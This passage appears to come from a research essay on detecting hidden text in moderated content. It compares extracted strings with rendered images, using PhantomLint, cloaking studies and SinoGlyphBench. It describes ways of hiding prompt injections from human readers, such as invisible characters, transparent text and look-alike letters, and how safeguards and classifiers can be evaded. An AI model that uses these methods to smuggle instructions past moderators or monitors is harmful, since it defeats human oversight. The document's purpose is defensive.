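Even a platform that cleans every copy can't delete every invisible character, because some scripts and many emoji need invisible joining characters, as Graves also warns. Programs also sometimes differ in which characters they treat as invisible.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, ran into this problem while developing a harmless use for such characters. They wanted to let authors mark their documents invisibly and later test whether a company had trained a model on them. They displayed 235 of Unicode's control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet. They kept the 130 that were invisible and didn't disturb the layout, but they caution that even these may be visible elsewhere.

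The characters also survived in some programs but not others. When the researchers put all 130 into a PDF, they could extract only 20 with one font and 2 with another. Copying the text out of the PDF recovered up to 20, depending on the viewer, and none in Firefox. All 130 survived on the four websites they tried. When asked to repeat a text, the chatbot DeepSeek reproduced all 130 and ChatGPT only 32. So a fixed list of characters to delete will be too short for some programs and too long for others.

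A soft hyphen marks a place where a long word may be split, and it normally appears only if the line breaks there, so whether a reader sees it can depend on the width of the window. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* describes "Display Hidden" modes, which reveal characters that are normally invisible. A platform could render messages in such a mode, but the resulting image would no longer match what people see.

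A proposal to the Consortium would instead change what people see. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, suggest that software should stop ignoring a "misplaced" invisible character and display the symbol for a missing glyph, often an empty box. A character is misplaced if it has no sensible function in its position, such as a control for musical notation with no music beside it. One reason they give for the change is attacks on AI systems. It would make some hidden text visible to both readers and image classifiers, but a single zero-width space inside "refund" meets none of the proposal's criteria.

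### The difference as evidence

A platform can keep both the extracted text and the rendered image and compare them, though the objection assumes it must choose one. A difference between the two is itself evidence. A shop may openly ask AI assistants to recommend it, and customers can judge the request for themselves. If the same request appears in white letters on a white page, that suggests the shop didn't want customers to know about it. Murray (2025) points out in *PhantomLint* that a filter working only on extracted text can't distinguish these cases. That paper, for example, quotes many instructions to AI systems, all in plain view.

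Khodayari and colleagues found signs that information about visibility makes models less likely to follow planted instructions. They had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 different planted instructions, most of them hidden. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, which doesn't indicate which text was hidden, and in 1.1% when they received either the page's source code or a structured outline made by a browser. A fifth of the source-code runs ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long, which makes source code look safer than it is. The outline caused errors in only 3.5% of runs, so its comparison with plain text is more reliable.

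A classifier can also lose the evidence of how a page displays its text. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated thousands of one-page PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions in the test set. A detector that also used information about how the PDF placed and drew its text caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

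The comparison favours the second detector, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained it, but not PromptGuard, on files from the same generator. Detectors that used the document's structure but not its words did much worse than the combined detector. The combined detector also struggled with some methods of hiding text that it had not been trained on. For one of these methods, it scored the file with the hidden instruction higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

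### A dual-view check

Comparing the picture with the string doesn't require a detector to learn each method of hiding text. Murray's program, PhantomLint, does this for PDFs and web pages. It goes through a document one block of text at a time:

1. It extracts the block's text and looks for wording similar to known instructions to AI systems. If it finds none, it moves on to the next block.
2. It finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and renders that area as an image.
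3. An OCR program transcribes the image.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the transcript.
5. If any missing words belong to the suspicious wording, it reports them.

In the notation used earlier, with D(s) for the picture and O for the OCR program, the hidden part of a string is

H(s) = the words in s that do not appear in O(D(s)).

Suppose the refund policy displays "Refunds within 30 days" and the string also contains "recommend this shop". The transcript contains only the first phrase, so H(s) is "recommend this shop". The image has to cover a small area. If "recommend this shop" also appeared openly elsewhere in the image, the program would find it in the transcript and detect no hidden text.

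PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made to test it, which covered nine ways of hiding text. It also detected hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and research papers, and raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. However, Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those on the program's list. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that PhantomLint would catch instructions with unfamiliar wording, which its first step might miss.

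The check is also slow, averaging 68 seconds per research paper on a 2021 laptop even though it ran OCR only on suspicious blocks. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a method for web pages that takes less computation because it reads the style of each piece of text, such as its size and transparency, from the browser instead of using OCR. The prototype checks mainly for tiny or transparent text, so it would need more rules to find text hidden in other ways.

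The picture and the string must come from the same copy of a page, because a website can send different versions to different visitors. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from popular sites twice, identifying themselves once as an ordinary browser and once as ChatGPT's page reader. About 74% of sites sent the same page both times, 21% refused the AI reader and 5% sent it something different. One news publisher sent AI readers a page with a bank's sponsored text that human visitors never received.

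A dual-view check would miss the sponsored text if it was visible in the AI reader's copy, because the picture and the string would agree. To find it, a platform would have to fetch the page again as a browser and compare the two copies. But pages change between visits as headlines and advertisements rotate, and a simple comparison by Chen and colleagues flagged 7.2% of sites for such ordinary changes. They then fetched the browser's version several times to learn how much each page normally varied. This cut the false alarms to 0.9% of sites, and in a separate test the method still found 97% of the differences they had planted.

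### What sets off a false alarm

Any word that the OCR program misreads will seem to be missing from the picture. Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and it flagged three, all wrongly. In two, the OCR program had misread letters outside the English alphabet, and in the third it had failed to read very small print. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

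PhantomLint wrongly flagged three of 3,257 papers, a rate of 0.09%, but even that could be too high where hidden instructions are rare. In the main part of their search, Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on about eight web pages per million. At PhantomLint's rate, checking a million pages would raise about 920 false alarms, more than 100 for each page with an instruction. The check is more practical for a company that uses AI to screen CVs, because hidden instructions are probably much more common in CVs than on web pages.

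PhantomLint's rate is also low because the program ignores hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction. A platform that reported every difference would flag much ordinary content. Emails, for example, often contain separate layouts for phones and computers and hide the one the recipient doesn't need. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email, but it studied messages that customers had reclassified, which may not resemble ordinary mail.

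Some people hide text for defensible reasons. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) concerns teachers who put invisible text in an assignment so they can recognise answers copied from a chatbot. One of the research papers Murray found contained a hidden request for AI reviewers to use a certain phrase, which would reveal whether a reviewer had relied on AI.

Fonts can make the displayed text differ from the stored text even when nothing is hidden from the reader. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes a program that browses websites from screenshots, reports that some sites store rarely used characters and display them as ordinary digits with a custom font. On one site this affected only 3.5% of a line, but that part was the value the program needed, so discarding every passage with odd characters would have lost it.

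Letters can also differ between the two views. An OCR program will probably transcribe "rеfund" with a Latin e, so the check will report the Cyrillic spelling as missing from the transcript. That is useful if someone was disguising the word, but the program might also transcribe part of "USB-кабель" in the wrong alphabet and cause a false alarm. The check also has to allow for joiners, which a transcript may omit even when the word needs them.

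Many of these cases are easy to settle if moderators see the missing words, not just a warning that something is missing. A hidden phone layout mostly repeats the visible message, and a misread name differs from the original by a letter or two. A hidden sentence addressed to an AI system fits neither pattern, and a moderator who reads it can judge whether it came from a teacher or a scammer.

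## The views compared, and used together

Comparing a message's string with its picture reveals text that people can't see. A platform can also have a classifier judge each view separately and then combine the verdicts. How much that helps depends on how accurate each verdict is on altered messages and how often both are wrong about the same ones. Most experiments so far have compared the views on tasks such as translation or trivia, but Wang and colleagues compared them on moderation.

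### The same messages as text and as pictures

The SinoGlyphBench test contains 980 Chinese messages from three existing collections, each with one of four labels. Hostile messages attack a social group, abusive ones attack somebody for other reasons, benign ones do neither, and context-dependent ones are too unclear to judge. Only hostile and abusive messages count as harmful.

The researchers altered characters in two ways. They split a character into its parts, so that 加 (add) becomes 力口, from 力 (strength) and 口 (mouth). They also replaced the parts with similar shapes from another script, such as カロ, the Japanese letters "ka" and "ro". 力口 and カロ look nearly the same but share no code points.

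Each message appeared in its original form and in versions that altered the words that decide its label, the surrounding words, or both. Twelve models received these versions as text, and the ten that accept images also received them as pictures. For every message, a model had to transcribe what it saw, write out the intended wording, summarise the meaning and choose a label. This produced 176,916 comparisons between a model's verdict on an altered message and its verdict on the original.

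To check legibility, two people looked at 572 altered characters without surrounding text and named the original character 99.13% of the time. Judging from the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 used shapes from other scripts, so the result mostly applies to split characters. Wang and colleagues had also left out substitutions they couldn't recognise themselves. Nobody tested whether people could read the whole altered messages or would still find them harmful.

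On the altered texts, the models kept 75.7% of the verdicts they had got right on the originals. Misses rose by 6.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4.7. The models kept 81.6% of their correct verdicts when only the surrounding words changed, 77.3% when only the deciding words changed, and 68.3% when both did. Misses rose by 12.5 points when both changed.

Accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, although the models lost a quarter of their correct verdicts. They had labeled about half of the original messages correctly, so the lost verdicts amount to some 12 points, and about 7 points' worth of wrong verdicts must have become right. Many of the changed verdicts probably involve borderline messages that the models classify unreliably in any form.

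### Each view's weakness

The comparison between text and pictures uses a smaller set of 157 messages, in which the deciding words and the surrounding words contain equal numbers of characters to alter. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that models kept. Wang and colleagues' averages cover twelve models for text and ten for pictures, so the middle row gives the text results for only the ten models that were tested on both.

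| View | Look-alike parts from other scripts | Characters split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 12 models | 76.2% | 83.6% |
| Text, the 10 models that also took pictures | 76.1% | 82.6% |
| Pictures, the same 10 models | 80.7% | 78.1% |

Pictures helped with look-alike parts and hurt with split characters. As text, カロ is a string of Japanese letters, and a model has to infer that they stand for parts of a Chinese character. In a picture, they already look like those parts. The split form 力口 consists of ordinary Chinese characters both as text and in a picture, so drawing it adds no information about the intended character but gives the model a chance to misread it. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

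The model still has to join the parts of a split character whether it receives text or pictures. A platform that switched from text to pictures would therefore replace one weakness with another.

The ten models labelled unaltered messages almost as accurately from pictures (64.3%) as from text (64.4%). This is a better result for pictures than those of PIXEL and the early OCR defence, which both lost accuracy on ordinary English, but it comes from large models that had already learned to read images.

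Eight of the ten models did better with pictures on look-alike parts, and eight did worse with pictures on split characters. If the view made no difference, at least eight of ten independent models would still lean the same way about one time in nine. These models aren't fully independent, since several share a developer and all judged the same messages. The opposite results for the two alterations make chance a less likely explanation, but a test on more messages would be worthwhile.

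The model mattered much more than the view. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept between 94% and 98% of its correct verdicts for every combination of view and alteration, while Intern-S1-Pro kept between 58% and 66%. A platform could gain more from a better model than from a different view, if it can afford to run that model on its traffic.

### Reading, recovery and judgement

Each model wrote out its transcription and the intended message, so the researchers could record the first step at which an answer went wrong. They counted a reading error if the transcription was too different from the displayed text, a recovery error if the intended message was wrong, and a judgement error if only the label was wrong. Of the answers about altered messages, 24.8% had a reading error, 12.0% a recovery error and 32.8% a judgement error. Another 30.4% had no error, and a few were invalid.

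These shares depend on how closely a transcription must match to count as correct. Under Wang and colleagues' stricter rules, reading errors rose to 33.8% and judgement errors fell to 26.5%. An error in transcription or recovery didn't always lead to a wrong verdict. The models chose the right label for about 45% of altered messages, so roughly a third of their correct verdicts came after such an error.

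Better reading can't remove the judgement errors, which were the largest group. Many of them probably have little to do with the alterations, since the models also mislabelled about half of the originals. People found the labels difficult too. Agreement between two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.333 for all 980 messages and 0.462 for a subset of 100 that they annotated in more detail. Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

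The annotators resolved their disagreements afterwards, but some of the models' "errors" may still be defensible readings. This casts more doubt on the absolute accuracy figures than on the comparisons between versions of a message, because every version keeps the same label.

Warning the models that characters might be disguised raised the share of correct verdicts they kept by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the view and the type of alteration. For two models from the Intern family, the share rose more when a text had alterations throughout, from 67.0% to 78.0% for split characters and from 54.8% to 63.0% for look-alike parts. These models improved less when the warning included worked examples of disguised characters.

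### What a fair contest would need

SinoGlyphBench gives the same model both views, which controls for the model's size but not for its training. A model may have learned from far more typed text than pictures of text. Extra training on rendered text can make up for this, but Xing and colleagues found that it didn't fully do so for the small model Janus-Pro 1B. That model correctly answered 42.7% of trivia questions presented as text and 27.1% presented as pictures, and the extra training raised the picture score only to 35.2%.

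Ideally, researchers would build models that differ only in their view. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models with the same design, starting values and source texts but different tokenizers. They then tested the models in five languages on questions altered in ways such as swapping in Cyrillic look-alikes or removing accents. A model that reads bytes and one with an unusual tokenizer handled the alterations much better than those with standard tokenizers. Extending the experiment to pictures would give moderators the comparison they lack.

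Even then, "equal training" would need a definition. Each TokSuite model trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model but 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. A pixel model would raise the same problem, because an image patch and a token hold different amounts of text.

Pixel models may also need longer to learn a task. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared PIXEL with BERT, which had learned from broadly similar English text. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 76% accuracy after two passes through the training examples. PIXEL stayed close to guessing for ten passes and reached 62% after 25, so a comparison that stopped after ten would have underestimated it. Once trained, PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT on misspelled text, although neither had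 been fine-tuned on misspellings. Rust and colleagues had included altered text in their fine-tuning, so this result is better evidence that some of the robustness comes from processing text as pictures.

A comparison must also hold the false alarm rate fixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on Anthropic's newer system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations before comparing how many attacks each missed. SinoGlyphBench records labels instead of scores, so its results can't be adjusted to a common false alarm rate.

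Test messages can contain clues that let a classifier succeed without making the intended judgment. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied tests in which a request's safety is supposed to depend on both a photograph and the words. On one set, a probe without access to the photographs still separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tests of altered text could have a similar flaw if only the harmful messages contained alterations, because a classifier could succeed by flagging anything odd. The harmless messages therefore need as many alterations as the harmful ones, as they have in SinoGlyphBench.

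People should then read the altered messages in full and say what each one means, with a separate test for each language. Chinese characters are easy to split into parts, but English has few equivalent alterations, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that alterations reduced their models' performance more in other languages than in English.

Finally, the test needs an adversary who knows the defence and searches for text that gets past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran automated attacks of this type against seven safeguards around an older open model. One safeguard, a classifier that checks prompts and answers, cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but another attack succeeded 19% of the time. SinoGlyphBench uses a fixed catalogue of substitutions and includes no such search. A fair test would run the search against each view separately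 and against the two together.

### Flagging when either view flags

Since text and pictures have different weaknesses, a platform could use both and flag a message if either view flags it. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose it receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. The text view misses 20% of the harmful messages, the picture view misses 25%, and each wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

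If the errors are independent, both views miss 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the 10,000 harmful messages, so the platform catches 9,500. A harmless message passes only if both views pass it, which happens 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. The other 1.99% of the 990,000 harmless messages become false alarms.

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First view alone | 8,000 | 9,900 |
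| Second view alone | 7,500 | 9,900 |
| Flag if either view flags | 9,500 | about 19,700 |
| Flag only if both views flag | 6,000 | 99 |

Adding the second view catches 1,500 more harmful messages but also raises about 9,800 more false alarms, or 6.5 for each extra catch. That may be acceptable for serious threats but probably isn't for mild insults, especially if the false alarms mostly affect people who write in several scripts.

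Requiring both views to flag a text nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also misses any harm that only one view can detect. For example, an invisible instruction to a model never appears in the picture, so the picture view can't detect it and the combined rule would always miss it.

The comparison in the table slightly favours the combined rule, because applying the first view could also catch more than 8,000 messages if the platform accepted 19,700 false alarms. A stricter comparison would hold the total number of false alarms fixed, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they combined classifiers. They averaged two classifiers' scores and set a threshold for the average, instead of accepting a flag from either one. Combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two separate classifiers did. The probe's scores were also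 less closely correlated with the other classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

### When both views fail together

Errors are seldom independent. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between misses, which is 0 when they are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the share of harmful messages that get past both classifiers:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

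With miss rates of 20% and 25%, the square root is about 0.173, so a correlation of 0.6 adds about 10.4 percentage points to the 5% that both would miss if their misses were independent. The same formula works for false alarms, with 1% in place of each miss rate. The table uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
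|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 19,701 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 8,980 | 16,761 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 8,461 | 13,820 | 8.5 |
| 0.87, the highest possible for these misses | 8,000 | 11,213 | no extra catches |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second view adds only 461 catches instead of 1,500. In the last row, it misses everything the first view misses, so it adds only false alarms. Misses and false alarms can have different correlations, and a platform would have to measure both. In the worst case, the misses overlap completely and the false alarms never coincide, so the platform still catches 8,000 messages but raises 19,800 false alarms.

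A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some pairs of classifiers. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) used two different methods to rate the severity of network intrusions. Each was wrong on about 19% to 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%, a correlation of 0.61. Both methods had learned from the same data and features.

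Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base design. If a platform gave one vision-language model both the string and the picture, the errors would probably overlap substantially, because the model would interpret the moderation policy the same way for both.

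SinoGlyphBench suggests that using two views could help with reading errors, which may differ between text and pictures. It would help less with veiled insults, because a model that misjudges one as text will often misjudge it as a picture too. Suppose that both views misjudge the same 10% of harmful messages and that the rest of their misses are independent. The total miss rates remain 20% and 25%, but the combined rule catches about 8,830 messages instead of 9,500. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two views failed on the same message, so the true figure can't be calculated from their averages.

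Measuring each classifier separately can also be misleading about how the complete system behaves. Alotaibi and Ahmed used results from seven individual safeguards to predict that the combined system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Some of those safeguards change the prompt, which two passive views would not do, but a platform should still test the exact combination it plans to use.

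### Checking only the disagreements

A platform can reduce the false alarms by flagging a message if both views flag it, passing it if neither does, and sending disagreements to a slower check by a larger model or a person. If the two views' errors in the example are independent, that check receives 3,500 harmful messages and 19,602 harmless ones, about 2.3% of the total.

Suppose the slower check catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, regardless of the results from the two views. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, including one that sends every flagged message to the slower check.

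| Rule | Caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Caught, correlation 0.6 | False alarms, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view alone | 8,000 | 9,900 | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Flag if either view flags | 9,500 | 19,701 | 8,461 | 13,820 |
| Check only disagreements | 9,150 | 1,079 | 8,319 | 6,372 |
| Check every flag from either view | 8,550 | 985 | 7,615 | 691 |

If the two views' errors are independent, sending only their disagreements to the slower check catches nearly as many harmful messages as flagging everything that either view flags, with about one-eighteenth as many false alarms. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, both views wrongly flag the same 5,980 harmless messages, which never reach the slower check because the views agree. Sending every flagged message to the slower check would correct most of those mistakes, but it would require about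 22,300 checks instead of 9,300 and would miss some harmful messages that both views had correctly flagged.

Neither version examines messages that both views pass. In the example, 500 harmful messages are missed this way if the two views' errors are independent, and 1,539 if they are correlated. McDonnell and colleagues found that 57.2% of their system's errors occurred when its two classifiers agreed. The system chose the more severe rating whenever they disagreed, and in 90.6% of the remaining cases where it underrated an attack, the classifiers had agreed. Strengthening one classifier made it slightly more accurate, but the two then disagreed less often, and a larger share of the errors occurred when they agreed. A platform that relies on disagreements should therefore also check a random sample of the messages that both views pass.

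Disagreement can also be a poor guide to which messages are uncertain. If both views give a message a 50% chance of being harmful, they agree perfectly, but the verdict is little better than a coin toss. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated groups of 3 to 50 classifiers and a review team that could check 10% of cases. Reviewing the cases with the most disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than reviewing those with the most uncertain average score. The simulation used artificial scores rather than real messages, but a platform can easily compare the two ways of choosing cases on its own data.

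A single view can also provide a measure of uncertainty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds, in which a probe decides the clear cases and sends those between the thresholds to a language model that needs more computation. In a trial of Anthropic's two-stage system on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second. A platform could likewise run the view that needs less computation on every message and add the other only for doubtful ones. This saves computation, but the second view can't catch harmful messages that the first confidently judges safe.

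The reasons for a disagreement can help decide who should settle it. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five versions of a language model judge 1,000 online comments, each told to emphasise a different concern, such as harm or free expression. A measure that used both the verdicts and the written justifications was better than counting votes at identifying comments that divided human annotators, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The link with human disagreement was strongest when the versions gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts.

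A platform with two views could similarly compare the words that each view recovers. If the words match but the verdicts differ, the difficulty is in the judgement, and a person who knows the policy should probably decide. If the words differ, a closer reading may be enough. The person or model that decides needs both the string and the picture, because a moderator who sees only the rendered message would clear a hidden instruction as a false alarm.
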